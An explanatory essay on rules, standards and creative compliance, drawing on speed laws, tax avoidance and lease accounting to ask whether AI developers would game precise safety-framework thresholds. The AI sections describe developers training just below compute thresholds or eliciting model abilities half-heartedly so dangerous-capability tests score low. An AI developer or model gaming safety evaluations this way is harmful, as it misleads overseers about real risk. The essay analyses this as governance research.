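# Rules, standards and creative compliance: would precise AI thresholds be gamed?

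## What are rules and standards, and what is creative compliance?

Legal duties are broadly either rules or standards. A rule is a legal command whose content lawmakers set before people act, such as a speed limit of 65 miles per hour. A standard is a command whose content someone decides afterwards, case by case, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. Lawyers and economists have long argued over which works better, including over creative compliance, the practice of satisfying the words of an obligation while defeating its purpose. Legislators and the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models now face the same choice when they write limits for AI. Precise limits let outsiders tell more easily whether a model has crossed one, but may also make it easier for developers to keep a model just within them.

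### Rules and standards

Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, illustrates the difference between rules and standards with two ways of limiting speed. Under a 65 mph limit, a driver at 66 has broken the law and a driver at 65 has not, whatever the circumstances. Under a law against driving faster than is reasonable, a court has to look into the driving conditions and decide whether the speed was reasonable for them. The 65 mph limit is a bright line, a rule that depends on a number or another feature that people can check with little judgement.

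California has an open-ended speed law. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 706. Basic Speed Law* (2025), a model instruction for civil juries, states that whether a speed was reasonable "depends on the circumstances", including traffic, weather and visibility. The driver's duty becomes definite only after the accident, when jurors hear this instruction.

Montana's courts had to decide whether a law of this kind was acceptable at all. In 1996, the state required daytime highway drivers to go no faster than was reasonable and proper under the conditions, but set no numerical limit. One morning that March, a patrolman followed Rudy Stanko for about eight miles at a steady 85 mph and gave him a ticket. Stanko's Camaro was nearly new, the road was dry and there was hardly any traffic, but the road was also narrow and hilly and had no shoulders. The patrolman thought 85 was too fast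 but offered no opinion on what speed would have been lawful. When the state's highest court asked the Attorney General how fast a driver could go and be sure of obeying the law, in a sound car on a clear day and a dry, quiet road, he replied that it depended.

In *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), the Montana Supreme Court struck down the speed clause as unconstitutionally vague by four votes to three. The majority held that drivers had no fair notice of the limit and that some 190 patrol officers were each applying their own. The Chief Justice, dissenting, remarked that other drivers had apparently understood the provision for forty-three years. Two more dissenters thought that 85 mph on that road was plainly unreasonable, wherever the exact limit lay. The dissenters have a point, because a standard can be clear enough about extreme cases. Most drivers never go near the limit, so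 the only ones who really need a number are those who want to drive as fast as the law allows.

Montana then adopted numerical speed limits. The Montana Code Annotated's *61-8-303. Speed restrictions* (1999) set a limit of 75 mph on interstate highways outside the larger towns. The 2023 version sets the limit at 80 mph and still requires drivers below that limit to go no faster than is "reasonable and prudent", so the section now contains both a rule and a standard.

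Most laws mix rules and standards in some such way. Korobkin treats pure rules and pure standards as the two ends of a spectrum, and he describes how a law can move along it while its text stays the same. If courts now and then excuse a driver who was rushing a sick friend to hospital, the 65 mph limit is still a rule. If they excuse speeding often and unpredictably, drivers can no longer tell in advance whether they will be excused, and the limit becomes close to a standard. Precedent can also move a standard toward a rule. If landlords must provide "habitable" apartments and courts treat it as settled that an apartment without heat fails the test, the standard now contains a small rule. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, an encyclopedia entry on the economics of law, goes further and classifies laws by how much of their content people actually know in advance, whatever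 the wording. A ban on releasing "hazardous" substances works almost like a list of chemicals if everyone knows that courts will rely on a certain government study.

Whether a law is a rule or a standard is separate from its complexity, which is a matter of how many distinctions it draws. A limit of 65 mph everywhere is a simple rule. Montana's present speed law is a complex one, with separate limits for rural interstates, urban interstates and other roads by day and by night, a definition of night (it begins half an hour after sunset), and an allowance of 10 mph for overtaking on a two-lane road in a marked passing zone. A driver can still work out the limit before setting off. Standards can also be simple or complex. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a simple standard, whereas the law Stanko was charged under listed traffic, brakes, vehicle weight, the grade and width of the road, its surface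 and the view ahead, but gave no indication of how to weigh them, so drivers could not work out a specific speed limit from it.

Kaplow calls the amount of detail "precision", which can mislead, because in ordinary speech a precise limit is one that leaves little to judgement, and such a limit may be very simple. He also disputes the common belief that standards are inherently more finely tuned than rules. He points out that tax codes are far more detailed than anything a jury would produce if asked what a taxpayer ought to pay.

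Lawmakers write a rule in advance, so it will fit some cases badly. A rule is over-inclusive when it forbids conduct that doesn't undermine its purpose, and under-inclusive when it permits conduct that does. If the purpose of a 65 mph limit is to prevent dangerous driving, the limit is over-inclusive for a careful driver doing 70 on a straight, dry, empty road and under-inclusive for somebody doing 60 in thick fog. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, could in principle treat both drivers correctly, but whether it does depends on the people applying it. Korobkin notes that courts make mistakes and that drivers misjudge what a court will think, so some go too fast without knowing it and others drive much more slowly than safety requires. Rules also have advantages. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argued that they usually cost more to write than standards but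 less to interpret and apply.

Under-inclusion is the more important defect for gaming, because people can adjust their conduct to fall just outside the rule. Korobkin imagines a rule against noise above 100 decibels in residential areas after ten at night. A reveller plays his stereo at 99 decibels beside an open window, six inches from a sleeping neighbour, although he could easily shut the window or put on headphones. Korobkin adds that the rule may even make things worse if other revellers change their behaviour to make as much noise as the limit allows. Unlike the driver in the fog, whose case the lawmakers failed to foresee, the reveller has read the rule and chosen 99 because of it.

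### Creative compliance

The reveller exploits a gap between the letter of the law and its spirit. *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, a study of how lay people judge culpability, follows Black's Law Dictionary in defining the letter as the literal meaning of the text, which marks the formal boundary between legal and illegal acts. The spirit is the purpose for which lawmakers wrote the text. Governments exploit the gap too. When the federal government threatened to withhold highway money from states that refused to enforce a national speed limit, Montana gave in but set the fine for speeding at $5, according to Montana Public Radio's *'I can't drive 55.' Why Montana's speed limits keep increasing* (2023). The state could show the federal government that it had a speed limit while giving drivers very little reason to slow down.

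Doreen McBarnet, a socio-legal scholar, has studied this sort of behaviour among taxpayers and companies in Britain and Australia. In *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, McBarnet (2001) distinguishes four responses to a tax bill. In committed compliance, people pay willingly. In capitulative compliance, they complain but pay. In non-compliance, they invent expenses, work for undeclared cash or carry their money out of the country in a suitcase. In creative compliance, people who can afford it pay lawyers to arrange the legal form of their affairs so that they can claim the tax does not apply to them. They keep to the letter of the law while "totally undermining the policy behind the words". Montana's speed limit was creative compliance, although it looked like capitulation.

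One of McBarnet's examples is British national insurance, a contribution that employers and employees both pay on wages. Financial firms began to pay part of staff salaries as large bonuses in shares, which were exempt from the charge. The government extended the charge to payments in any commodity traded on a recognised exchange. Firms then switched to fine wine, which was not traded on a recognised exchange but which employees could turn into cash at once.

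Creative compliance, such as paying people in wine, differs from evasion because it does not require anybody to lie. An evader breaks the law and hopes the authorities will not find out, while a creative complier can argue openly that the law does not apply. McBarnet cites the Ralph Report, an Australian review of business taxation, which called tax avoidance a "misuse or abuse of law rather than a disregard for it". The distinction is useful to people who use these schemes, since a scheme can fail in court without anyone calling it a fraud. But "perfectly legal" is only a claim until a court has ruled, and McBarnet observes that the claim often succeeds simply because nobody contests it. The line between creative compliance and fraud can also blur. Australia's tax commissioner complained that competition in the market had pushed some arrangements towards fraud.

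Ordinary planning is harder to separate from creative compliance. Somebody who saves through a pension for the tax relief is also using the text of the law to pay less, as the legislature hoped they would. The Ralph Report recommended that Australia's general anti-avoidance rule, a broadly worded clause that lets the authorities undo abusive arrangements, spare people who use features of the law "in a straightforward and ordinary manner". Whether a move is ordinary or abusive then depends on what the law was for, and people can disagree about this in good faith, especially where the law began as a compromise. Nobody can identify creative compliance from the text alone, so in that respect the concept is itself a standard.

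According to McBarnet, creative compliance happens because the law always leaves some room for argument and some people treat the law as material to work on. She thinks rigid definitions and thresholds suit these people best, because they can see from the wording exactly what to avoid, but she also found them exploiting broad principles.

### Thresholds for AI

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer says how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models, such as help with making biological weapons or with large cyberattacks. The first appeared in September 2023. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, which introduced the idea of such frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it.

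Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability at which a developer must apply stronger safeguards. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the frameworks as procedures for deciding when a system has reached such a level and what should follow. OpenAI has a "High" threshold for a model that can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, and it commits to not releasing such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. Words like "meaningful" and "sufficiently" make this commitment closer to a standard than a rule. A compute threshold is much more like a speed limit, because it is a set amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs. Computation is only a rough guide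 to what a model can do, so the threshold will be over-inclusive for some models and under-inclusive for others.

A developer whose model crosses a threshold may have to build new safeguards, protect the model more heavily against theft and delay its release. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared, nine contain conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. The burden grows with the level of danger. Anthropic (2026), explaining a revision of its own framework, reported that it had put its first demanding set of safeguards in place at reasonable cost, but that those for higher levels might be impossible for one company to implement alone. The company wrote that it could have defined the higher safeguards so that compliance was easy, but that this would "undermine the intended spirit" of the policy. Unlike a taxpayer, a company that writes its own limits can change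 them, and Anthropic openly rewrote its commitments instead. METR's *Published company policies* lists four further versions since.

Some ways of staying below a threshold serve its purpose. For example, a developer that keeps dangerous biology out of the training data may end up with a safer model. But a developer might also train a model with slightly less computation than the threshold allows and add the missing ability by other means, or test its own model half-heartedly. Testers have to draw out a model's abilities, which is known as elicitation, and weak elicitation produces a low score.

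Vague thresholds also cause problems. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve companies' documents, found the commitments so vague that outsiders struggle to predict what a company will do or tell whether it has kept its word. More precise thresholds would be the natural remedy, but McBarnet's work gives a reason to hesitate. The question is whether developers would game precise thresholds, keeping to the words while defeating the purpose, and whether the thresholds would be worth having even if some did.

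## When does a rule serve better than a standard?

Economists usually treat the choice between a rule and a standard as a question of cost. In an early analysis, *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, Ehrlich and Posner (1974) thought that standards were better than rules at fitting the law's demands to different circumstances. In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, Diver (1983) applied a loose version of their classification of costs to the work of government agencies. Kaplow (1992) then examined at which stage the costs of each kind of law arise, and how often.

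### Retiring a pilot

Diver's main example is the retirement of airline pilots. American regulators at the time barred anyone from flying a commercial aeroplane after his sixtieth birthday. Suppose the regulator wants to retire a pilot once the expected cost of his accidents exceeds the cost of finding and training a replacement. It could keep the age limit, or it could instead forbid anyone to fly who "poses an unreasonable risk of an accident". Or it could publish tables that disqualify pilots with certain combinations of age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and many other measurements.

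Diver compares the three versions by their transparency, accessibility and congruence. A law is transparent if its words have a clear meaning that everyone accepts, accessible if people can apply it to a real case without much effort, and congruent if it produces the behaviour the lawmaker wanted. The age limit is transparent and accessible, but it grounds many pilots who should keep flying and may let others fly who should stop. The ban on unreasonable risk looks the most congruent, but people will disagree about what it means. The tables might sort pilots accurately and leave little to opinion, but they are hard to apply.

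Diver doubts that a fourth version could escape these difficulties. An exemption for fit sixty-year-olds would still need a test of who is fit. "Reasonably healthy" is vague. Requiring people to press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is perfectly clear, but those abilities have little to do with flying.

Since no wording is best in every respect, Diver proposes that rule-makers add up the costs to society, considering how many people will comply, how much harm over-inclusion and under-inclusion will do, and what the rule costs to make and apply. The cost of making a rule includes getting the rule-makers to agree, which is one reason legislatures and large commissions often settle on vague wording. The cost of applying a rule matters most to agencies with many cases. Of four agencies whose penalties Diver had studied, the Mine Safety and Health Administration had the most cases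 and the most transparent way of setting fines.

### Writing, learning and enforcing

In Kaplow's model, a law has three costs: lawmakers have to write it, people have to learn what it requires of them, and officials have to enforce it. With a rule, most of the work comes at the start. Before lawmakers can list the substances that nobody may release into the water supply, someone has to study the substances and decide what level of each is safe. Lawmakers can avoid that work by writing a standard that bans "hazardous" releases, but then every firm that handles chemicals and every court that hears a case has to do some of it.

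Lawmakers do the work of writing a rule once, and it saves effort every time somebody uses it. Rules therefore tend to be better for conduct that is frequent and similar, and standards for conduct so varied that any one situation is rare. Kaplow gives the example of dry cleaners and garages, many of them small businesses that have to get rid of the same few fluids. Hardly any of them could work out the environmental effects alone, so it makes sense for lawmakers to specify the permitted disposal methods in advance. If hardly anyone uses a substance, most of the situations that a rule would cover may never arise.

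Suppose that a rule costs $1,000,000 to write and $10 per use, while a standard costs $100,000 to write and $100 per use. The rule costs $900,000 more at the start but saves $90 per use, so it becomes cheaper overall after 10,000 uses. The rule's total cost is about five times the standard's after 1,000 uses ($1,010,000 against $200,000), but only about a fifth of it after 100,000 uses ($2,000,000 against $10,100,000).

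A "use" here is any occasion when someone has to work out what the law requires, whether to decide how to act or to judge somebody else. The number of court cases is a poor guide to the number of uses. Kaplow points out that a rule may lead countless people to comply with very little effort or expense, without producing any litigation. Negligence produces many lawsuits, but some concern situations so unusual that nobody would have thought of writing a rule for them.

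The form of the law also affects behavior, because people who can easily find out what it requires are more likely to comply and less likely to give up harmless activities for fear of punishment. Kaplow adds that a standard's fine distinctions are wasted if people can't predict them. If a factory manager learns only at trial how the court distinguishes one spill from another, the distinctions won't change what the manager does.

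How much this matters depends on who looks up the law. In *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, Eric Posner (not the Posner who wrote with Ehrlich) describes three cases. If nobody will look up the law, whether it is a rule or a standard, the legislature need only compare the cost of writing a rule with the cost of judging accidents. If everybody will take legal advice either way, it must also count the lawyers' fees. If people will look up a rule but will not pay for an opinion on a standard, it must also count the accidents that the rule would prevent. Real populations include all three kinds of people, so the legislature also needs to know the proportions.

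Posner doubts that any legislature has such numbers. If it holds hearings to collect them all, it will have learned enough to write the rule, and making a court collect them again would be wasteful. If it relies on guesses, it needs a reason to think guessing is cheaper than study, then a reason for that, and so on without end. He observes that in practice legislatures and courts mostly imitate earlier law. The objection is serious for laws near the break-even point. It matters less for a speed limit, which drivers use so often that an estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred without changing the answer.

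### Too much care or too little

The break-even calculation treats uncertainty as an expense, but uncertainty also changes how carefully people act. Calfee and Craswell worked out how it does this in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission. Later writers usually cite their 1986 article on the subject.

Let *x* be the amount of a harmful activity, such as the tonnes of waste a factory discharges. The factory gains B(*x*) from it. If p(*x*) is the chance that a court will find that amount unlawful and D is the penalty, the factory will choose the *x* that maximises B(*x*) − p(*x*)D. In the main version of the model, D equals the total harm done, so it also rises with *x*.

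Uncertainty has two opposite effects on this choice. The factory may escape liability, so it discounts the penalty and takes less care. But each reduction in *x* also lowers the chance of being liable, which is a reason to take more care than the law would ideally require. Let D′ be the extra harm from a little more waste, and p′ the extra chance of liability. At the level of *x* that is best for society, the factory will want to discharge more if (1 − p)D′ is greater than p′D, and less if it is smaller.

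Suppose the factory gains 12*x* − *x*²/2 from discharging *x* tonnes and does *x*²/2 of harm, both in thousands of dollars. The gain exceeds the harm by most at 6 tonnes. If the factory knows the legal limit is 6, it will discharge 6. If it knows only that the court will choose a limit between 5 and 7, with every value equally likely, its best choice is about 5.1. If the limit could be anywhere between 0 and 12, its best choice is about 6.6. The average limit is 6 in all three cases, but the factory discharges too little when the law is slightly vague and too much when it is very vague.

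Economists often recommend dividing the penalty by the chance of punishment, so that offenders who are punished half the time pay double. Calfee and Craswell show that this is too harsh when the penalty already equals the full harm and the chance of liability depends on how the offender behaves. Where a vague standard would otherwise make people too careful, the best penalty is less than the harm.

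These results assume that people judge the odds correctly. Korobkin describes experiments in which people read the same facts about a lawsuit and thought the facts favoured whichever side they had been assigned. Companies that think this way will tend to find their own conduct reasonable, so a vague standard will restrain them less than the model predicts.

Large companies often ask for clear rules. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, explain that a company gains nothing from far exceeding a legal requirement but loses if the regulator disapproves, so greater uncertainty mostly hurts it. They are not surprised that well-advised corporations lobby agencies to clarify vague standards and even accept less favourable rules if they are clear. So a company that asks for a precise limit isn't necessarily planning to game it.

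Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024) argue in *Differentiation Through Legal Uncertainty* that vagueness can also be useful. When everyone knows the required level of care, people with very different costs of care all choose exactly that level, because meeting it frees them from liability. A vague standard has no such cutoff, so people who can take care cheaply take more of it. People also guess what is "reasonable" partly from their own situation, so those who can take care cheaply tend to assume that others can too, and expect a strict standard.

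A simple standard can thus lead different people to take different levels of care, even though the state doesn't know their individual costs. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci offer this as a partial defence of the older view, which Kaplow had criticised, that standards adapt better to circumstances. They also admit that this can go wrong. If the law forbids "abnormally dangerous" activities, people may judge what is normal by their own activity and underestimate their chance of punishment. The makers of an unusually dangerous product are then the most likely to misjudge the law.

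### When only the companies know the costs

In Kaplow's model, anyone who pays for the research can find out what the law ought to require. But often the best requirement depends on companies' compliance costs, which only the companies know. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, consider a regulator deciding whether banks should hold more capital, which makes the banking system safer but costs some banks much more than others. With a rule, the regulator first announces the requirement, based on its own estimates. With a standard, the banks act first, and the regulator observes them before setting one requirement for all. Any bank that has fallen short then has to adjust at extra cost.

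A standard can work well if there are many small banks. In one of the paper's examples (with the figures multiplied by 100), extra capital at one bank is worth 50 to the public and costs the bank either 10 or 100. The regulator has no idea what share of banks have low costs. The expected cost is 55, which exceeds the benefit, so the best rule is to demand no extra capital, and the gain is zero. Under a standard, the low-cost banks raise their capital at once and the high-cost banks wait. The regulator can therefore count the low-cost banks and demand more capital if they make up over 55 per cent. After an adjustment cost of 5 for each bank that has to change, the expected gain is 7.6 per bank.

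A single large bank will realise that its initial choice of capital affects what the regulator later requires. Suppose that extra capital is now worth 75, that there is an 80 per cent chance that the bank has low costs, and that adjusting later would cost a further 70. Under a standard, the bank keeps its capital low. When the regulator reviews it, forcing a change would cost at least 80, including the 70 for adjusting late, and gain only 75, so the regulator leaves the bank alone. If the regulator had announced a rule requiring the extra capital at the start, the expected net gain would have been 47, a benefit of 75 less an expected cost of 28.

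Kotowski and colleagues conclude that a rule is better for a single company when late adjustment is expensive and the company's costs are probably low. A standard is better when adjustment costs are moderate. The bank then raises its capital because it fears being forced to change later, and the regulator sets a lenient requirement because it knows that only a high-cost bank will find it worth paying to reduce its capital again. If there are three possible levels of capital, a regulator might do best to rule out the lowest in advance and choose between the other two later.

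The rule has this advantage only if the regulator is willing to enforce it. A bank could ignore the rule and leave the regulator with the same choice between an expensive correction and none. The paper assumes that the regulator would insist, because an agency that fails to enforce its announced rules may suffer for it elsewhere. It also assumes that nobody gets around the rule while obeying its wording, a problem Weisbach had raised in earlier work on tax.

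### Notice, equal treatment and control of officials

Some arguments for rules have little to do with cost. People should be able to find out what the law forbids before they act, and the majority's complaint about Montana's speed law was that drivers could not. Diver adds that a transparent rule promotes equal treatment, because it defines which cases are alike and makes the result depend less on who decides them. It also limits what officials can do. Diver cites a state court that stopped a liquor board from refusing any more licences until the board had written rules explaining what it meant by the "public interest".

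Officials are hardest to control when they work far from their supervisors, as tax and workplace safety inspectors do, and Diver finds that the agencies employing these inspectors have especially transparent rules. Judges also need supervision. Korobkin notes that a judge with a personal agenda can misapply either a rule or a standard, but a mistake about a rule is easier to see and correct on appeal.

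One objection to rules is that they guarantee equality only in the respects they mention. Diver points out that a ban on pilots whose surnames end in a vowel would be perfectly transparent and would treat all such pilots alike, but nobody could defend it. A rule can also be so long and intricate that ordinary people never learn what it requires. Strict rules also produce demands for exceptions. One federal court told the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, that it had to consider requests for waivers from its rules. An agency that spends much of its time on such requests may save little by using a rule instead of a standard.

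A rule can also become outdated. Korobkin imagines a safety device that is too expensive to be worth installing one year and cheap the next. A rule that excuses manufacturers from fitting the device is right in the first year and wrong in the second, while a duty to take every precaution worth its cost is right in both. He concludes that standards are better where technology changes quickly. Kaplow is less convinced, because lawmakers can revise rules, as they constantly do with tax codes, and a rule gives people guidance in the meantime. Rapid change also makes it harder to predict what a court will decide under a standard.

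### A handful of AI developers

On the simplest version of this analysis, standards suit AI safety better than rules. Only a few companies build the most capable models. If ten of them each consulted a legal threshold 50 times a year, they would take twenty years to reach the 10,000 uses at which the rule in the earlier example becomes cheaper. An AI threshold is unlikely to last that long, and each complete rewrite would cost another $1,000,000 and delay the break-even point by about 11,000 uses. Diver's observations about licences also favour standards. Regulators usually write looser standards for licences than for prohibitions, because licensing cases tend to be few and complicated, and a simple rule would decide many of them wrongly.

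But the saving on each use matters as much as the number of uses. A saving of $90 might be realistic for a driver or a dry cleaner. Deciding whether a model gives "meaningful" help to someone making a biological weapon could take months of testing and expert argument. If a rule saved $90,000 each time, it would pay for itself after ten uses.

A rule saves that much only if people can easily check whether a model has crossed the threshold. Compute thresholds are easy to check, since a developer with proper records can add up the operations used in training and an inspector can verify the total. A precise pass mark on a test of dangerous abilities is less helpful, because people can still argue about whether the testers tried hard enough to elicit those abilities. In Diver's terms, a compute threshold is transparent and accessible but not very congruent with the rule's purpose, while a capability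 threshold fits that purpose better but is harder to apply.

The small number of developers can also be an argument for rules. Like the single large bank, a leading developer can expect its own conduct to influence what a regulator later considers reasonable. If safeguards are much more expensive to add after an AI system is finished, the developer may do little at first and count on the regulator not to insist on them later. A rule announced before training would remove that temptation. But the regulator would have to set the rule with little idea of what compliance costs, and in the model that kind of uncertainty is a reason to prefer a standard. Diver also recommends transparent rules for harmful conduct that is easy to conceal, and outsiders can't easily see what happens inside an AI company.

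In most of this reasoning, it is an advantage that people can easily learn what a rule requires. Kaplow allows for an exception when people are trying to evade the law, as some taxpayers are. Detailed rules written in advance may help them do so, and some uncertainty about the law may therefore be desirable. A small business that reads a list of permitted disposal methods will probably follow it, but a large AI developer can afford the kind of advice that McBarnet's creative taxpayers bought.

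## How does avoidance change the case for precise rules?

In Kaplow's cost model, lawmakers estimate how often a situation will arise to decide whether it deserves a rule. In *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999), the legal scholar David Weisbach pointed out that in tax, that frequency depends partly on the rule. If a published rule happens to treat an unusual transaction generously, advisers will notice and their clients will start doing it. Lawmakers therefore can't ignore a transaction just because it is rare.

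*Double Blind Lawmaking and Other Comments on Formalism in the Tax Law* (Levmore 1999), a reply to Weisbach, warns that uncommon cases can become common. A 65 mph limit wrongly allows people to drive at 60 in thick fog, but drivers don't seek out fog to take advantage of this, so the gap stays about as small as lawmakers expected. People do seek out gaps in tax rules, so a slightly under-inclusive rule can become a very under-inclusive one. Over-inclusion doesn't grow in this way, because if a rule taxes a rare transaction too heavily, people avoid the transaction and it becomes rarer.

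### The mixing bowl

Weisbach's example is a transaction tax lawyers call a mixing bowl. American law generally taxes owners on the rise in their property's value when they sell it or swap it for something of a different kind. Suppose Ann has farmland worth $1,000,000 that cost her $200,000, and Ben has a patent worth $1,000,000 that cost him $100,000. If they swap, Ann's taxable gain is $800,000 and Ben's is $900,000. At a rate of 20 per cent, they owe $340,000 in total.

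Two other rules make it possible to get round this. People can put property into a partnership without paying tax, because someone who pools assets with a business partner hasn't cashed them in. A partnership can also give property to its partners tax-free, which makes it easier to reorganise a business or close it down. So Ann and Ben form a partnership. Ann puts in the land, Ben puts in the patent, and the partnership then gives the patent to Ann and the land to Ben. They have made the same swap but owe no tax for now. The law carries Ann's old cost of $200,000 over to the patent, so she will pay tax if she ever sells it, but that may be decades away.

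Both partnership rules are sensible, and partnerships rarely have a business reason to hand out property crosswise like this. A lawmaker writing the rules for the first time could easily have thought the case too unusual to mention.

Congress and the Treasury have since patched the rules several times. In 1984 Congress provided for taxing a contribution and a linked payout as a disguised sale. The Treasury's regulations then presumed a sale if the two transfers came within two years of each other, and no sale if they were further apart. *The Common Knowledge of Tax Abuse* (Gergen, 2001) describes the predictable response of a taxpayer set on the scheme, who puts up with the cost and inconvenience of staying in the partnership with the buyer for two years. Congress also taxed the partners if the property changed hands through the partnership within five years, and later extended that period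 to seven.

Each patch to the rules needs further patches. Ann might sell her share of the partnership in the third year, or the partnership might exchange her land for other land before handing it over. The rules have to cover each case, so they become longer for every partnership, including the great majority that never meant to disguise a swap.

Weisbach concluded that a standard can keep the law simpler. Lawmakers could keep the two short partnership rules and add a clause that denies their benefits to anyone who abuses them. If the clause deters people like Ann and Ben, the mixing bowl stays rare and lawmakers can continue to ignore it.

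The clause doesn't have to catch people who benefit from a gap by accident. Gergen's example is American couples who would pay less tax if they were single. The law looks at their marital status on the last day of the year, so some couples divorced in December and remarried in January, and the courts refused to treat them as single. But Gergen thinks that a couple who divorced after a holiday quarrel and then changed their minds should count as divorced for that year. A few such couples don't harm the tax system.

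Critics say it is unfair to treat two people in the same position differently because of their motives. Gergen replies that criminal law and accident law do this all the time, and that tax rules measure income imperfectly anyway, often to save trouble. Someone who deliberately exploits the imperfection has a weaker claim to keep the benefit than someone who never noticed it.

### From one use to four hundred

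Suppose that each mixing bowl costs the public $50,000 in advisers' fees, the trouble of running a pointless partnership and the harm done by raising the missing tax elsewhere. This figure excludes the tax itself, which somebody else can pay. Suppose also that a provision to stop mixing bowls would make 50,000 ordinary partnerships each spend $20 a year checking whether it applied to them, for a total of $1,000,000 a year.

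If the scheme is used once a year, the loss is $50,000 and the provision costs more than it saves. If advisers sell the scheme to 400 clients a year, the loss is $20,000,000 and the provision is worth twenty times its cost. It breaks even at 20 uses a year. A lawmaker who counted transactions before publishing the partnership rules would have found only one and would not have written a provision for it.

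Now suppose 100 of the clients can get around the provision by waiting two years. They cost the public $5,000,000, so a second provision is worthwhile. If 40 of them can get around that too, a third provision costing another $1,000,000 will prevent $2,000,000 of losses. Each provision prevents more losses than it costs, but ordinary partnerships now spend $3,000,000 a year reading provisions aimed at others.

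A catch-all clause has costs too. If it worries one partnership in a hundred enough to buy a $5,000 legal opinion, those opinions cost $2,500,000 a year, which is more than the cost of one patch but less than the cost of three. And if half of the 400 clients go ahead despite the clause, they still cost the public $10,000,000. The case for the clause is therefore strongest where one patch is likely to require more and where officials are willing to enforce the clause.

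Levmore was not sure the problem deserved so much effort. He suggested that people's adaptation to tax rules might be "annoying but not terribly inefficient". The result in the example depends on each mixing bowl costing the public $50,000. If each cost only $2,000, 400 of them would cost $800,000, and lawmakers should not write even the first provision. Weisbach shows that the number of uses can grow very large, but somebody still has to show that each use does real harm.

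### Rules that nobody can see

Levmore also described the problem as one of timing. The government publishes its rules, taxpayers then design their transactions, and whoever moves second has the advantage. If the government wrote its rules after seeing the transactions, it would have the advantage and might abuse it to raise more money. Taxpayers who feared this might give up worthwhile transactions.

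He suggested a "double blind" rule, which the government writes in advance but does not fully reveal. It might announce that investors will get the lower tax rate on capital gains if they hold an asset for a required period of between three months and five years, then disclose the exact period only after the end of the tax year. Investors couldn't sell one day after the period ended, because they wouldn't know its length, and officials couldn't adjust it to what investors had done. Anyone who wanted certainty could hold the asset for five years.

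Such a rule is as precise as any other, since the holding period might be exactly 14 months. It would defeat planners by being secret, whereas a standard does so by being vague. The secrecy would still harm some investors, who would hold assets much longer than they needed to. Levmore gives a similar warning about speed limits: drivers who face a huge penalty for doing 56 in a 55 zone, and who don't trust their speedometers, may drive at 45. He does not claim that double blind rules have been shown to work anywhere. He adds that if hiding the rules seems a bad idea, perhaps planning around them was never such a serious problem.

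### What people do with vagueness

Uncertainty can burden even taxpayers with nothing to hide. Gergen gives the example of a company that changes its legal form just before a merger to qualify for tax-free treatment. He expects that most tax lawyers would say the change will be upheld, but that cautious ones would advise running the company in its new form for a "decent interval" before the merger. Nobody knows how long that is, or whether the wait is needed.

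Some critics go further and say that judges who strike down tax schemes are relying on instinct. Gergen quotes one judge who accused his colleagues of using a "smell test". Gergen replies that good tax lawyers generally know when a scheme is risky, and that the outcome is unpredictable mainly in borderline cases. This makes vagueness less of a threat to ordinary taxpayers, but the protection goes largely to those who can afford good tax lawyers.

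Anti-abuse clauses are also one-sided. The government can look past the form of a deal to its substance, but a taxpayer who has chosen an unfavourable form usually can't. Levmore compares this to an airline that gives away the seats of passengers who reach the gate less than fifteen minutes before departure but pays passengers nothing if the plane is late. He thinks most taxpayers would accept this, because letting them choose the better treatment afterwards would cost the government money and raise everyone's tax rates.

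Other tax scholars have defended deliberate uncertainty, arguing that nervous taxpayers may report more of what they owe. Osofsky (2011), in *The Case Against Strategic Tax Law Uncertainty*, accepts that this economic argument is appealing but advises against acting on it. *When the IRS Prefers Not to*, an article on how the American tax authority deals with derivatives, also argues against uncertainty. It concedes that clear lines almost always lead to new tax planning, but prefers them to a system that leaves honest planners unsure of their position while the authority often fails to pursue the worst abuses.

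People can exploit a standard when enforcement is weak, but they can also turn it into a rule. Gergen notes that even where the law has no fixed waiting period, officials and planners develop unwritten rules of thumb about what counts as abuse, and taxpayers then arrange their affairs around them. Precedent has the same effect more openly. Levmore observes that courts often declare certain arrangements safe, which shows later taxpayers what to copy. A standard may therefore resist gaming best when it is new.

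### The race between rule-writers and engineers

Accounting has the same problem, and its rule-writers are particularly slow. Sunder (2011), in *Paradox of Writing Clear Rules*, describes the American rules on leases. A company that leases an aircraft for most of its useful life has in effect bought it with borrowed money, but would rather not show the debt in its accounts. In 1976 the standard setters required the company to show the debt if the payments were worth more than 90 per cent of the aircraft's value, or if the lease ran for more than 75 per cent of the aircraft's life.

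Companies hired specialists, known as financial engineers, to write leases that fell just short of both lines. In *Financial Reporting and Financial Engineering*, Sunder argues that the engineers can always do this, because accountants decide how to record a lease but don't set its terms. Each clarification of the rules shows the engineers more clearly where the lines are. Sunder writes that a standard may take three years to write, while a way around it may take less than three hours to find.

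Dye, Glover and Sunder (2014), in *Financial Engineering and the Arms Race Between Accounting Standard Setters and Preparers*, present a general theorem that standard setters cannot eliminate all financial engineering, however they write their standards. The essay uses the history of leases, not a move-by-move model of the arms race, to show that companies respond faster than standard setters do.

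The theorem undermines the hope that the right wording, whether vague or precise, will end the race. But it doesn't mean all wordings are equally bad. Dye and colleagues discuss choosing between standards according to how much engineering each one encourages, which would make little sense if the amount were always the same. They also think other things contribute to the problem, including managers' pay, limited disclosure, transactions that are hard to audit and the attitudes of courts. Some of these may be easier to change than the wording.

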